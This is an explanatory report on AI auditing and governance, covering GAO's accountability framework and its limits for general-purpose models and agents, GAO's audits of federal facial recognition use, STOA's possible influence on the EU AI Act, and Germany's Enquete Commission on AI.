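GAO designed the framework around systems with a defined purpose, and the claims model fits it well. A general-purpose model fits less easily, because staff may use the same chatbot to draft letters, summarise medical records and write code. An auditor can treat each use as a separate system with its own goals and tests. The monitoring questions also help, because vendors keep updating their models and old test results may no longer apply.

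Sometimes, though, auditors have no goal to test an AI system against. According to GAO's audit of AI purchases, the General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's buying, acquired software for tracking building maintenance, and the vendor included a customer service chatbot the agency had not asked for. An auditor could fault the agency for having no goal for the chatbot, but would have nothing to measure its performance against.

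Auditing one use at a time also reveals little about what else a model can do. GAO's questions cover unknown risks and tests in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave, but they include no method for finding out whether a model could help someone build a weapon. A benefits agency that rents access to a chatbot is poorly equipped to investigate that, so the developer or a specialised testing body would have to.

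Agents also make the framework harder to apply. GAO described three levels of supervision: a person makes each decision, a person watches and can step in, or the system acts with no human override. Its example of the third was Mayhem, a program that finds and repairs software flaws by itself, so GAO had considered autonomous systems. But an agent may take dozens of steps to finish one task, and some steps need more supervision than others. Letting an agent read a claim, for example, is much safer than letting it send a payment. The framework has no specific questions about which accounts an agent can use or how quickly someone can stop it. Auditors could easily add those questions, but measuring how well an agent works is harder because many existing tests don't suit agents, as GAO said in its 2025 Spotlight on the subject.

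Secret training data make the framework hardest to apply, because five of its eight data practices concern the data used to develop a model. GAO's solution in 2021 was to write access to data and models into contracts. Forum participants pointed to Canada, whose government keeps the right to inspect and test vendors' automated decision systems, including proprietary software. Such terms work only if the buyer has enough bargaining power and asks for them before signing. GAO later found, in its work on generative AI, that leading developers treat many details of their training data as trade secrets.

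An agency without access can still test a model's answers. But the test questions may have been in the model's training data, and nobody can rule that out without knowing what the data contained. The benefits agency could reduce this risk by testing the model on recent claims that the agency has never released. It would learn how well the model handles those claims, but not what caused any errors or what might go wrong with a new kind of claim.

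One defense of the framework is that auditors are supposed to adapt its questions. GAO said from the start that not every practice applies to every system, and at Homeland Security it left out 20 practices and some of the questions under the rest. In early 2026, GAO was still recommending the framework to agencies that use generative AI. Adapting the questions works well where the framework merely lacks one, such as a question about an agent's access to accounts. It helps less where the vendor won't provide the evidence to answer a question, or where nobody has developed a reliable test. It also gives auditors a lot of discretion, so two of them could choose different practices and reach different verdicts on the same system.

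One forum participant warned in 2020 that existing tests might not give enough confidence in a system. In such cases, GAO advised relying less on the AI, supervising it more closely, or redesigning it so that people can test it properly. For example, a benefits agency that can't get adequate evidence about a chatbot could still use it to draft letters for staff to check, but not to process claims.

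## What did the GAO find about federal use of facial recognition?

Facial recognition software compares photos of faces to identify people or confirm their identity. GAO has audited federal use of it several times since 2016 and found that many agencies started using it before they had basic controls. In 2021 it reported that 13 of 14 agencies using outside systems in criminal investigations lacked complete information on which ones their staff used. In 2023 it reported that agencies had run about 60,000 searches before requiring any training in the technology. Of 196 FBI staff who had accessed one service, only 10 had taken a facial recognition course.

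### How a face search works

An investigator starts with a probe, a photo of an unknown person that might come from a security camera or a social media post. The software finds the face, turns it into a template (a mathematical description) and compares it with the templates of photos in a gallery. It then returns the most similar faces as candidates. The investigator reviews them and looks for other evidence, such as a witness or phone records, before concluding who the person is.

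The photo databases that these systems search vary widely in size. According to GAO's *Facial Recognition Technology* (June 2021), the FBI's main system searched over 40 million photos. Clearview AI, which sells searches to police, had about 3 billion photos from public websites, and more than 30 billion by 2023.

A larger gallery is more likely to include the right person, but it also contains more strangers who look similar. Suppose an algorithm mistakes one stranger in a million for the person in the probe. In a gallery of 40 million photos, it would find about 40 false matches, and if the person isn't in the gallery, every candidate would be wrong.

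Accuracy also depends on the quality of the photo and on who is in it. GAO cited NIST, which tested 189 algorithms and found in 2019 that accuracy often differed widely by race, sex and age, though a few algorithms showed no detectable difference in false matches. A false match can lead investigators to an innocent person. The U.S. Commission on Civil Rights examined three federal departments in *The Civil Rights Implications of the Federal Use of Facial Recognition Technology* (2024). The harms it described included wrongful arrests, according to The Record's *Federal civil rights watchdog sounds alarm over DOJ, DHS and HUD use*.

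### Outside systems that headquarters didn't know about

In 2016, GAO audited the FBI's use of facial recognition, and in 2020 it audited the technology's use at airports and borders. Six Democratic members of Congress then asked for a review of its use across federal law enforcement. Gretta Goodwin, the GAO director in charge, said one goal was to provide the "lay of the land", according to Defense One's *20 Federal Agencies Used Face-Recognition Tech in 2019-20* (2021).

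GAO emailed a questionnaire to 42 federal agencies that employ law enforcement officers, and all 42 replied. It interviewed or questioned the ones that owned or used facial recognition technology, and compared their answers with contracts, websites and privacy documents. Twenty agencies had owned a system or used someone else's. Fourteen used the technology in criminal investigations, and all 14 had used systems from outside the federal government, such as a state's driving licence database or a commercial service. Ten of the 42 agencies had used Clearview AI.

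Only Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had a way to track which outside systems its staff used, and it was still setting that up. The other 13 agencies had none. Officials at one agency told GAO that employees did not use outside systems, then polled them and learned that they had run more than 1,000 searches on one such system. Criminal investigators at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) said they did not track use because they did not own the systems.

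An agency can't check a system's accuracy or privacy protections if it doesn't know that its staff are using it. The photos that staff send to the system's owner may also reveal an investigation. A leak of facial data can do lasting damage because people can't change their faces the way they can change a password.

Six agencies searched for faces from the protests and unrest that followed the police killing of George Floyd in 2020, and three searched for faces from the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. All said they were looking for people suspected of crimes.

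The survey probably missed some use. Some employees had to answer from memory, so GAO asked about outside systems over two years instead of five. The public version also omits details that agencies considered sensitive, including how much they used Clearview AI.

GAO judged the agencies against general federal standards for internal control, not its AI accountability framework, which it published the same month. It recommended that each of the 13 agencies track the outside systems its staff used and then assess the risks. Twelve agencies agreed with both recommendations. The Postal Service only partly agreed with the one on tracking, saying its inspectors already tracked some systems.

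### Unlocking phones and opening doors

A separate GAO survey from August with the same main title, *Facial Recognition Technology* (2021), covered all uses of the technology by 24 agencies in fiscal year 2020. Eighteen of the agencies used it. The most common purpose was letting staff unlock their work phones with their faces, which 14 agencies did.

Six agencies used facial recognition to generate leads in criminal investigations, five used it to control access to buildings and other places, and ten planned to expand their use by 2023, according to the security news site HSToday. The trade publication Biometric Update reported that five agencies used it to watch locations for people on watchlists.

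GAO's June survey found 14 agencies using facial recognition in investigations, and its August survey found only six, because the August survey counted whole departments, including all 15 in the president's cabinet, while the June one counted separate agencies within them. The August survey also defined facial recognition broadly. The legal news site Lawfare noted that the definition included software that only detects whether a picture contains a face, so the total of 18 is a poor measure of how many agencies were identifying strangers.

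### Sixty thousand searches

GAO's *Facial Recognition Services* (September 2023) examined seven agencies in the Justice Department and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). These were the agencies in the two departments that had reported the most facial recognition systems, so they do not represent all of law enforcement. The audit covered four services run by companies or non-profit groups, including Clearview AI and Thorn, which helps investigators find sexually exploited children.

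The agencies had recorded about 63,000 searches between October 2019 and March 2022, or 69 a day.

| Agency | Recorded searches | Did it require facial recognition training by April 2023? |
|---|---|---|
| FBI | About 34,500 | No |
| Homeland Security Investigations (part of ICE) | 16,678 | Yes, from March 2021 |
| Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) | 5,250 | No, but had stopped using the services |
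| Marshals Service | 4,093 | Yes, from February 2023 |
| Secret Service | 1,886 | No, but had stopped |
| Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) | 549 | No, but had stopped |
| Customs and Border Protection (CBP) | Unknown | No |

The true total is higher because CBP had no count, the FBI had none for one of its services, and Thorn recorded only the latest search for each photo. At the three agencies that had stopped, headquarters had not known that staff were using free trial accounts.

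Agencies ran about 60,000 of these searches before they required training. Some of the staff may have taken voluntary courses or general privacy training, so GAO did not show that untrained people ran all 60,000. At the FBI, GAO compared the names of 196 staff who had accessed Clearview AI with training records and found that 10 had completed the course. The FBI said more had done so since.

FBI officials told the bureau's AI Ethics Council that staff in one unit had to take training before using Clearview AI, but the FBI only recommended the training. The council judged the unit's use of Clearview AI ethical partly because of this mistaken information.

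Even after Homeland Security Investigations began requiring training, 15 of the 106 staff who used Clearview AI did so without first finishing the courses. They ran 569 searches, 21 percent of the total in that period.

GAO also found that none of the seven agencies had fully met the privacy requirements it examined. Some CBP officials had not thought of the photos they sent to outside services as personal information. Only three of the seven agencies had facial recognition policies that addressed civil rights and civil liberties. GAO made ten recommendations on training, privacy and policy, and the two departments agreed to all of them.

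### What auditors could see

GAO needed the FBI's training records and a list of Clearview AI's users to work out that 10 of 196 FBI users had taken a course. The experts at its 2017 forum on AI could say that police were using software to identify faces and that such tools might be biased, but they could not have produced that figure without those records. An FBI official on an expert panel might well have said that training was mandatory, as officials told the ethics council.

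Even the agencies' headquarters didn't have all the facts. The agency that found more than 1,000 searches discovered them only because auditors asked a question it couldn't answer from its files. Expert panels are more useful for questions that can't be answered from records, such as whether police should search for faces at protests.

### Which recommendations did agencies carry out?

GAO's web pages list the status of each recommendation. The latest entry for the 2021 audit is from March 2026. For the 2023 audit, GAO last updated the status of open recommendations in January 2026 for the Justice Department and June 2025 for DHS.

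| Recommendation | Total | Implemented | Closed as no longer valid | Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Track outside systems (2021) | 13 | 11 | 0 | 2 |
| Assess their risks (2021) | 13 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| Training, privacy and policy (2023) | 10 | 7 | 0 | 3 |

Some agencies made substantial changes. The FBI made training mandatory in December 2023. CBP let both of its services expire and told staff to stop using them. The Marshals Service cut its active Clearview AI accounts from 103 to three during the audit, and its other staff must now ask one of those three users to run a search.

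The agencies were also slow to respond. The FBI did not give GAO its risk assessments until June 2025, four years after the audit. ATF and DEA still have no tracking system. Both say they are waiting for the Justice Department, which issued an interim policy in December 2023 and then put the final policy on hold.

GAO also marked a 2023 recommendation that the department plan when it would issue a policy as "implemented" because of the same interim policy. That was reasonable, since the department had issued one, but a reader who sees only that status would not learn that the final version has stalled.

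GAO closed four of the risk recommendations because agencies said they had stopped using outside systems and had no plans to resume. For the Park Police, GAO also reported that the Interior Department, which oversees the force, had recommended a moratorium and had received assurances in 2024 that none of its law enforcement agencies were using the technology. *Clearview AI operational at BIA months before new facial recognition procurement* (Kimery, 2026) reports that another Interior agency, the Bureau of Indian Affairs, had Clearview AI in operation by 2026, months before it published a notice seeking six accounts for missing-person cases. The 2024 assurances may have been true when they were given, but they were out of date by 2026.

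### Pressure from Congress

Members of Congress have used these audits to press agencies in public. At a 2019 U.S. House hearing, the chair of the oversight committee complained that the FBI had not carried out recommendations GAO made in 2016. Five were outstanding, according to Biometric Update's *FBI and TSA legal footing criticized at house committee facial recognition hearings*. By June 2021 the Justice Department had addressed all six recommendations from the 2016 audit. The hearing may have helped, though the timing alone can't prove it.

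GAO testified on its findings before a House subcommittee in July 2021, weeks after releasing them. The subcommittee's top Democrat and top Republican agreed that facial recognition needed "some kind of meaningful regulation and oversight", ETCentric's *House Calls for Regulating Use of Facial Recognition Software* reported.

Congress gave its most direct instruction through the Justice Department's 2022 funding law. In an accompanying report, a House committee told the department to develop ethical policies on facial recognition. GAO did not claim credit for this, but it reported that department officials said they had set up a working group on the subject in February 2022 partly because of GAO's reports since 2016. That group drafted the department's policy.

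In May 2022 President Biden ordered a scientific study of facial recognition and a review of best practices for police. As of September 2023, no federal law or regulation required specific training for Justice Department or DHS staff who used facial recognition in criminal investigations. The EU was already negotiating limits on police use.

Some critics thought GAO had asked for too little. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, had joined more than 40 other organisations in calling for a ban on police use, according to Reason's *Federal Law Enforcement Is Running Roughshod Over Facial Recognition Privacy, Says GAO*. GAO recommended that agencies keep track of the systems, on the assumption that they would go on using them. This is normal for an audit, because GAO leaves it to Congress to decide whether a programme should exist.

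### Immigration agents and Mobile Fortify

In 2023, officials told GAO that ICE had not used Clearview AI to enforce immigration law or remove people from the country. Two years later, DHS gave immigration agents a phone app called Mobile Fortify to identify people they stop. The app draws on government databases with more than 1.2 billion face images, according to Bloomberg Government's *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026). A Wired investigation quoted in beSpacific's *ICE and CBP’s Face-Recognition App Can’t Actually Verify Who People Are* cited an estimate that ICE had used the app more than 100,000 times. Wired also reported that the app can't reliably identify people in the street, and that DHS approved it only after abandoning its own privacy rules.

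GAO's recommendations give little protection here. The 2021 recommendations concern systems outside the federal government, and the 2023 audit covered only services from companies and non-profits. An agency could carry out every recommendation and still search the government's own databases without proper checks. One 2023 recommendation addressed privacy procedures more generally, but GAO closed it after DHS reviewed its agencies' compliance in April 2024, a year before the app appeared.

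Other auditors have continued to find problems. In October 2026, the DHS inspector general, the department's internal watchdog, found that the agency responsible for airport security was not properly safeguarding passengers' facial recognition data, according to *DHS Inspector General Finds That TSA is Not Properly Safeguarding Passenger Facial* (Cope and Ladun, 2026).

### Nobody counted the wrong matches

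In its 2021 and 2023 audits of law enforcement, GAO did not try to measure how often searches pointed to the right person. It relied on NIST's tests for evidence of accuracy, but those tests can't show how well an agent judges the list of candidates that a search returns for a blurred photo. GAO described two cases in which a search helped to convict someone, one of child sexual exploitation and the other of arson. Agencies supplied both examples, and two successes out of 63,000 searches don't show how many of the others went wrong. GAO also did not judge the quality of the training courses, because there are no national standards to compare them with.

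GAO could find out more by sampling searches and following each one to the end of its case. Homeland Security Investigations would be a practical place to start because its staff are supposed to record the result of every search in the case file.

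## What did STOA's studies say, and did they shape the EU AI Act?

STOA's studies reached the members of the European Parliament who worked on AI, but there is little evidence that the studies changed the wording of the EU's AI Act. In 2020 a parliamentary committee cited five STOA works when it asked for a law on AI. Several of STOA's later proposals resemble parts of the final Act, but someone else had already made most of them.

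The AI Act regulates AI according to the risk it poses. It bans a few uses, sets strict requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, and requires disclosure for some others. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the Act in April 2021. Parliament adopted its own version in June 2023, by 499 votes to 28 with 93 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023). Parliament then negotiated with the Council, which represents national governments, and approved the final text in March 2024. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules, some to December 2027 and others to August 2028, and banned apps that make fake nude images of people, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

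### What the studies proposed

In 2019 STOA published two studies of algorithms that make or support decisions about people. *Is algorithmic transparency and accountability necessary and/or feasible?* (Kritikos, 2019) reported that STOA's chair, the Greek member Eva Kaili, had requested both. Researchers at Inria, France's national institute for digital science, wrote the first and argued that publishing source code does little for the people affected, most of whom can't read it. Explanations can reveal a fault, but they can't guarantee that a system is safe or fair. The researchers cared more about accountability, which requires a system's provider or operator to show that it meets the requirements. They suggested impact assessments, audits and certification, and wanted supervisory authorities to have the right to inspect source code and, if necessary, training data.

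Ansgar Koene of the University of Nottingham led the second study, the European Parliamentary Research Service's *A governance framework for algorithmic accountability and transparency* (2019). His team reviewed existing proposals for making organisations answer for their algorithms. They found that market pressure mostly didn't work and that companies tended to regulate themselves only after journalists or whistleblowers had damaged their reputations. They also thought the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, was unlikely to be enough. Their four options covered public education and support for watchdogs, accountability for public bodies that use algorithms, oversight and legal liability for companies, and international coordination. A regulator could do anything from offering developers small incentives to testing their systems before sale.

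Much of this is now in the AI Act. Developers of high-risk systems will have to show that they comply before selling them, and authorities can get access to training data and, under stricter conditions, source code. Before using many of these systems, public bodies will have to assess the effect on fundamental rights. But Koene's team had taken its proposals from published literature, including one for impact assessments by public authorities, so the Act's drafters could have found them without STOA.

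STOA published four more studies in 2020. *The ethics of artificial intelligence*, by Bird, Fox-Skelly and colleagues, surveyed ethical concerns and the guidelines that governments and other bodies had written in response. A brief based on the study, with the same title (2020), identified gaps that future laws could fill, including who should be responsible for AI's decisions, how much energy AI uses and how it affects human relationships.

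The other three came out in June. Giovanni Sartor examined how the GDPR applies to AI and concluded that the law needed clearer guidance more than major changes. This need not conflict with the conclusions of Koene's team, who were writing about algorithmic decisions in general rather than personal data. Boucher's *Artificial intelligence* (2020) explained the main techniques to non-specialists and set out a wide range of possible measures. *Artificial intelligence: From ethics to policy* (2020) focused on AI in the public sector and proposed that organisations log their ethical decisions before they start using a system.

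By 2021 the Commission had a draft law, and STOA's contractors could comment on particular articles. *Tackling deepfakes in European policy* (van Huijstee, van Boheemen and colleagues, 2021) drew on a literature review and interviews with nine experts, and other experts reviewed its policy options. It proposed measures for each stage of a deepfake's path, from the software that makes it to the people who see it. In one of its scenarios, an investigative journalist discovers a fake pornographic video of herself. In principle the law protects her, but only the person who made the video is liable, and that person is probably anonymous. The study therefore also proposed duties for software makers and online platforms, and legal and psychological support for victims.

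Some of their options had obvious drawbacks. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Tackling deepfakes in European policy* (2021), a brief on the study, acknowledged that keeping the best detection tools secret would stop makers of deepfakes from learning to evade them, but would also keep the tools from people with good reasons to use them. Requiring people to identify themselves before they upload certain content would help to catch offenders, but anonymity also protects activists and whistleblowers.

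In December 2021 STOA published a study of biometrics, the measurement of physical or behavioural features such as faces and voices. In it, Gloria González Fuster and Michalina Nadolna Peeters examined the draft AI Act's rules on identifying people, sorting them into categories and detecting their emotions. They warned that EU law focused on identification and missed many other uses of biometrics that could harm people's rights, according to the abstract in LSTS's *New study on biometrics & AI by STOA*.

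STOA published two more studies in 2022. *Regulatory Divergences in the Draft AI Act* covers the different obligations of public bodies and companies, and *Auditing the Quality of Datasets Used in Algorithmic Decision-Making Systems* covers bias in data. STOA continued to follow generative AI after the Act passed.

### Parliament asks for a law

The best evidence that STOA's work reached legislators dates from before the Commission's draft. The European Parliament can't formally propose EU laws, but it can ask the Commission to do so. In October 2020 its legal affairs committee made such a request in *Framework of ethical aspects of artificial intelligence, robotics and related technologies* (2020). The committee wanted binding rules, particularly for high-risk technologies, and a supervisory authority in each country, and it attached a draft law. Parliament adopted the request that month,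 and the Commission published its own proposal six months later.

The committee's report names STOA and lists five of its publications, including Koene's framework, the ethics study and the 2018 collection *Should We Fear Artificial Intelligence?*, so someone working on the report knew of them. But they appear in a long list at the beginning, with no indication of which recommendation each one supports. Committees can also cite a study to support something they have already decided.

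The same list contains the Commission's White Paper of February 2020, which had already proposed special rules for high-risk AI, and the ethics guidelines that the Commission's expert group published in 2019. The Commission was therefore planning a law before Parliament asked for one. STOA may have helped members decide what they wanted from the law, but that influence is harder to trace than the origin of a clause in the Act.

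### AIDA and the policy departments

STOA is one of several bodies in Parliament that have studied AI. The Special Committee on Artificial Intelligence in a Digital Age (AIDA) was a temporary committee of politicians that ran from September 2020 to March 2022. It held 30 hearings and ten workshops, according to *Navigating the AI frontier* (Chiappetta, 2023). Parliament's policy departments are staff units that commission studies for particular committees. STOA's staff work in the European Parliamentary Research Service, where other units also publish on AI. A list compiled by STOA (2021) attributes two studies from September 2020, on ethics and liability, to one of those units.

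AIDA's main product was the European Parliament's *Report on artificial intelligence in a digital age* (2022), which stated Parliament's views and did not amend the AI Act. The German conservative Axel Voss led the drafting, and progressive groups complained that he had focused too much on international competition (Bertuzzi, 2022). The final text called for regulating each AI system in proportion to its risks, according to Mangin's *European Parliament sets out a roadmap to 2030*. Parliament approved it in May 2022 by 495 votes to 34. Dragoş Tudorache, who chaired AIDA, was also one of the two members leading Parliament's work on the Act, so what he learned at AIDA could easily have affected the negotiations.

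The report's list of sources includes 11 studies it credits to the policy departments and at least five from STOA, on ethics, the GDPR, AI in general, deepfakes and surveillance at work. The STOA studies are easy to miss because the list credits them to the research service. It also credits the research service with the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence and Law Enforcement* (2020), which a policy department commissioned, so citation counts based on these labels will be wrong.

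### From proposal to final article

Citations are even less useful for tracing STOA's influence on the Act itself, because members don't footnote their amendments. Another way is to compare the Act's text at each stage.

| Subject | STOA's 2021 proposals | Commission, April 2021 | Parliament, June 2023 | Final Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote biometric identification | Ban some live facial recognition; apply the same rules to recordings | Ban live use by police in public places, with exceptions | Ban all live use in public places; allow searches of recordings only for serious crimes and with a court's approval | Ban live use by police, with exceptions; apply looser rules to recordings |
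| Deepfakes | Make software build in labels; narrow the exceptions; treat deepfake software as high-risk | Users must label deepfakes, with broad exceptions | Clearer labels; makers of generative AI must also disclose | Software must mark its output; users must label deepfakes, with narrower exceptions |
| General-purpose models | No specific duties | No specific duties | Assess and reduce risks; register models | Document all models; test the most capable ones and report serious incidents |

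### Facial recognition in public

Remote biometric identification means recognising people at a distance, usually by their faces and without their cooperation. Police can do it live, by scanning a passing crowd, or afterwards, by searching recordings and photos. EU lawyers call the second kind "post" identification. Most of the American investigators in GAO's audits were doing this second kind.

The Commission's draft listed both live and after-the-fact ("post") biometric identification as high-risk, but banned only live identification by police. The STOA study recommended applying the same rules to both, according to Digital Policy Alert, a service that tracks technology regulation. The study also proposed banning systems that use biometric data to sort people into sensitive categories, such as ethnic groups.

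Parliament's 2023 text was close to these proposals, but the timing makes it unlikely that STOA was the main reason. In June 2021 the EU's data protection authorities had called for a ban on remote identification in public places and on sorting people by ethnicity, political views or sexual orientation. That October, two months before STOA's study, Parliament adopted a report calling for a ban on biometric mass surveillance. Biometric Update's *European Parliament wants to keep option for biometrics surveillance ban* reported that the vote was 377 to 248 and that an attempt to remove the passage had failed by a wider margin.

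EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, was making the same case, arguing that searching recordings can do even more harm than live identification, according to Biometric Update's *Defining remote biometric identification technically and legally*. Muller (2023) noted in *Biometric Recognition* that by March 2023 the two members leading work on the Act were among those who wanted a wider ban than the Commission's.

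A policy department had also published its own biometrics study in August 2021, for the legal affairs and petitions committees (Pingen, 2021, *Study on Biometric Recognition and Behavioural Detection*). Its lead author, Christiane Wendehorst of the University of Vienna, wanted Europe to restrict these techniques. She proposed a new legal term, "biometrics-based data", to cover systems that detect emotions or sort people without identifying them (Digital Watch, *European Parliament publishes study on biometric profiling*). Parliament's 2023 text defined a nearly identical term, "biometric-based data".

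The unusual term points to the policy department's influence, and it is much better evidence than an opinion that many people share. The final Act dropped the term, but it defines biometric data more broadly than the GDPR does and doesn't require that the data identify anyone. This also addressed a gap that STOA's studies had criticized, whoever was responsible for the change.

González Fuster had also written the policy department's 2020 study on AI and law enforcement, so members may have known her arguments before she wrote for STOA. AIDA's report cites the 2020 study but not her STOA study, although it lists another study from January 2022, a month after her STOA study.

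Parliament eventually gave up part of its ban. By November 2023 it was considering allowing limited live identification in return for concessions elsewhere, according to Biometric Update's *EU considers some remote biometric identification in a trade-off for prohibitions*. The final Act lets police use live identification to find certain victims and missing people, to prevent an imminent threat such as a terrorist attack, or to locate people suspected of serious crimes. They normally need advance approval from a court or an independent authority. The Act does ban systems that use biometric data to infer people's race, religion, political opinions or sexual orientation, with some exceptions for police work. STOA had therefore got one of its main proposals on biometrics into the law, or had at least supported a measure that was adopted.

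### Labels on deepfakes

STOA's study on deepfakes is the most plausible case of influence on the AI Act. *Fighting abusive deepfakes* (2021), published by the European Science-Media Hub, a media platform that STOA runs, claimed that the study's findings "directly support" the coming AI Act and the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. But the basic duty to label deepfakes can't have come from the study, because the Commission had proposed it three months before the study came out.

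Van Huijstee and colleagues identified weaknesses in that duty. Only the person using the software had to add a label, and they thought someone making a malicious deepfake was unlikely to do so voluntarily. They suggested having the software add labels itself. They also worried that the exceptions for police work, art, science and free expression were so broad that many deepfakes would go unlabelled.

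The final Act deals with both problems. Providers of generative AI must mark its output in a form that other software can detect, as far as this is technically possible. Artists and satirists must still disclose a deepfake, but they can do so in a way that doesn't spoil the work. The Act keeps the exception for police.

This is a close match, but labelling at the source was not a new idea. The study itself described a Chinese law, in force since January 2020, that required app providers to label deepfakes. Image generators and ChatGPT also became popular between the study and Parliament's vote, which gave members an obvious reason to regulate the companies behind them. According to SCL's *European Parliament adopts AI Act with overwhelming majority*, Parliament's 2023 text required providers of generative AI to disclose that its output was artificial, partly to help people recognise deepfakes.

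Legislators did not accept the proposal to classify deepfake software as high-risk, which would have required risk assessments and human oversight. Fernandez (2021) pointed out in *Deep fakes* that the Commission's draft relied on minimal transparency rules while other jurisdictions were making malicious deepfakes a crime. Van Huijstee's team had suggested that the EU could prohibit some uses, such as pornography made without consent, and cited research that more than 95 percent of deepfakes were pornographic. Legislators left out such a ban at first, but the July 2026 amendment added one for apps that produce fake nudes. Van Huijstee's 2021 study is unlikely to have been the reason, because five years had passed and these apps had become much easier to use.

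### General-purpose models

The Commission's draft regulated AI by its intended use, so general-purpose models fitted it as poorly as they fit GAO's accountability framework.

STOA's studies from 2019 to 2021 didn't solve this either. They came closest with a proposal that makers of deepfake software, as well as its users, should have legal duties. The 2020 ethics brief also listed AI's energy use among the neglected problems, and the final Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document their models' energy use. But many other people were worried about AI's energy use by then, so this similarity is weak evidence that the brief shaped the Act.

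The Council was the first of the EU's legislators to adopt a position on general-purpose AI, in December 2022. ChatGPT had come out only a week earlier, so the Council must have started work on the subject before then. Parliament's committees went further in May 2023, adding duties for "foundation models", large models that developers can adapt to many tasks. Inside Privacy's *EU Parliament's AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models* (2023) called this perhaps the most significant change from the Commission's and Council's drafts. The final Act requires all providers to document their models, with some exemptions for open-source ones, and to publish a summary of the training data. Only providers of the most capable models must test them for safety and report incidents.

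### STOA's claim and the independent evidence

STOA's own account is more generous. The European Science-Media Hub's *STOA’s key work on artificial intelligence* credits STOA with "feeding the discussions" in Parliament that led to the AI Act. The citations from 2020 and 2022 support that modest claim. The same page calls STOA's work "fundamental" in preparing debates on other laws, including the Data Act and the Cyber Resilience Act, but offers no evidence for this.

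Anne Goldmann and Sandra Plümer studied the narratives about AI in parliamentary documents from 2020 to 2024. These hardly changed, even after the release of ChatGPT, according to CAIS's *How the European Parliament discussed Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Throughout, the documents presented AI as something that governments could control with coordinated rules. If Parliament had settled on this view by 2020, STOA's studies of 2021 and 2022 probably didn't change it much. STOA's earlier studies might have helped to form it, but a comparison that begins in 2020 can't show whether they did.

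The law can also change in important ways while the story members tell about AI stays the same. Parliament added its duties for foundation models during these years, and members could easily fit them into their belief that AI needed regulation. Goldmann and Plümer's finding therefore counts against STOA having changed how Parliament thought about AI after 2020, but STOA may still have changed some technical details.

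Chiappetta analysed what 24 AIDA members said at two hearings in autumn 2021, one on bias and one on data, and judged their understanding of the subject limited. One member asked whether a decision could still be discriminatory if the AI had used objective, well-structured data. Another was confident that AI systems could correct their own biases. Koene's team had explained in 2019 how unfairness can enter a system at many stages of its design, but at least some members had apparently not absorbed this.

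Some of her judgements seem harsh. She treats a question about whether AI can create its own selection criteria as a sign that the member thought AI was sentient, but the question was reasonable, because machine learning systems do find patterns that nobody chose for them. She also warns that members ask questions for party reasons, and she studied only two of AIDA's 30 hearings. One of her examples is encouraging for advisers. AIDA held a separate hearing on bias, which it had not originally made a priority, partly because experts had raised it.

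Evangelos Palaskas's *General-Purpose AI regulation* examines the rules for general-purpose models more directly, using documents, a survey and interviews with members and staff. According to its preliminary findings, Parliament secured the definition of general-purpose AI and new provisions on it. The paper also reports that members drew on suggestions from civil society and on Parliament's earlier resolutions on digital ethics. Its abstract doesn't mention STOA. But the October 2020 resolution on the ethics of AI came from the committee that had cited five STOA works, so some of STOA's ideas may have reached the negotiators through it, even if they never read the studies.

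## What did Germany's Enquete Commission and the TAB conclude?

From 2018 to 2020, a Bundestag Enquete Commission of politicians and experts negotiated more than 230 recommendations on AI. Its members agreed that AI should serve people but split over how strictly to regulate it. In 2023, TAB explained ChatGPT to a parliamentary committee in a paper that, unlike the commission's work, was a technology assessment. TAB wrote the paper in ten weeks and deliberately offered few policy options.

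### Nineteen politicians and nineteen experts

The Bundestag set up the commission in June 2018 to study AI's effects on society, the economy and the environment, and to draft recommendations for lawmakers. It had 19 members of parliament and 19 experts, whom the political parties nominated. The liberal FDP nominated Aljoscha Burchardt, a computational linguist who belonged to no party. In *Künstliche Intelligenz* (Burchardt, Kurz and Ullrich, 2019), a panel discussion held the day after the commission first met, he said that a small group with one member from each party would set the general direction.

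The commission then divided into six project groups, on the economy, the state, health, work and education, mobility, and the media. Each group wrote its own report, and the whole commission identified common themes, such as data and law. Members who disagreed with the majority could attach a dissenting opinion, and others could reply to it. The final report of October 2020 (Bundestag paper 19/23700) followed 94 meetings and included 71 dissents and six replies, according to Schröder and Röspel (2020), two commission members who compiled a shorter edition for trade unionists.

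The experts often took sides. Six of them signed a dissent on data with eight members of the conservative CDU/CSU. Only four of the six also signed the conservatives' dissent on media markets, so they evidently decided case by case.

The socialist Left Party abstained on the report as a whole. Peter Felser of the far-right AfD said his party had voted for it, but he called it the lowest common denominator, according to the Bundestag's record of the November 2020 debate, *Stenografischer Bericht* (2020).

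### Human-centred AI

The commission's guiding idea was "human-centred AI", meaning that applications should serve people's well-being and dignity, benefit society and leave people in control of their own lives. Members expected this to earn the public's trust and hoped that trust would help AI "made in Europe" succeed commercially (Bundestag 2020, English summary).

Every party could accept the idea of human-centred AI. Marc Jongen of the AfD asked in the debate who wouldn't want it. Because the idea was so widely acceptable, it settled few policy disagreements. A conservative who wanted companies to share more data and a socialist who wanted tighter control of the same companies could both call their policy human-centred.

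The recommendations for each field were more specific, though some were still vague.

| Field | Examples of recommendations |
|---|---|
| Economy | Fund growing start-ups and give them more public contracts; create legal test zones; pay for ambitious projects that benefit society |
| State | Offer services around the clock and in several languages; regularly check decisions made with AI for discrimination |
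| Health | Let people release their health data voluntarily and withdraw consent later; set up a national health care register |
| Work | Keep people in charge of personnel decisions; involve employees early; expand training |
| Mobility | Coordinate planning, research and law across all forms of transport |
| Media | Limit the personal data used to target political advertising; restrict automatic upload filters; tax platforms' AI-based services |

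The commission considered how officials may use AI. German law lets a computer issue an official decision by itself only where a statute explicitly allows it and leaves no room for judgement. An office that must pay a benefit to everyone who meets fixed conditions could therefore automate its decisions if a statute permitted it, but an office that may grant or refuse a permit could not. Courts must be able to review how officials use that discretion, so they need the reasons for a decision, which neural networks don't reveal.

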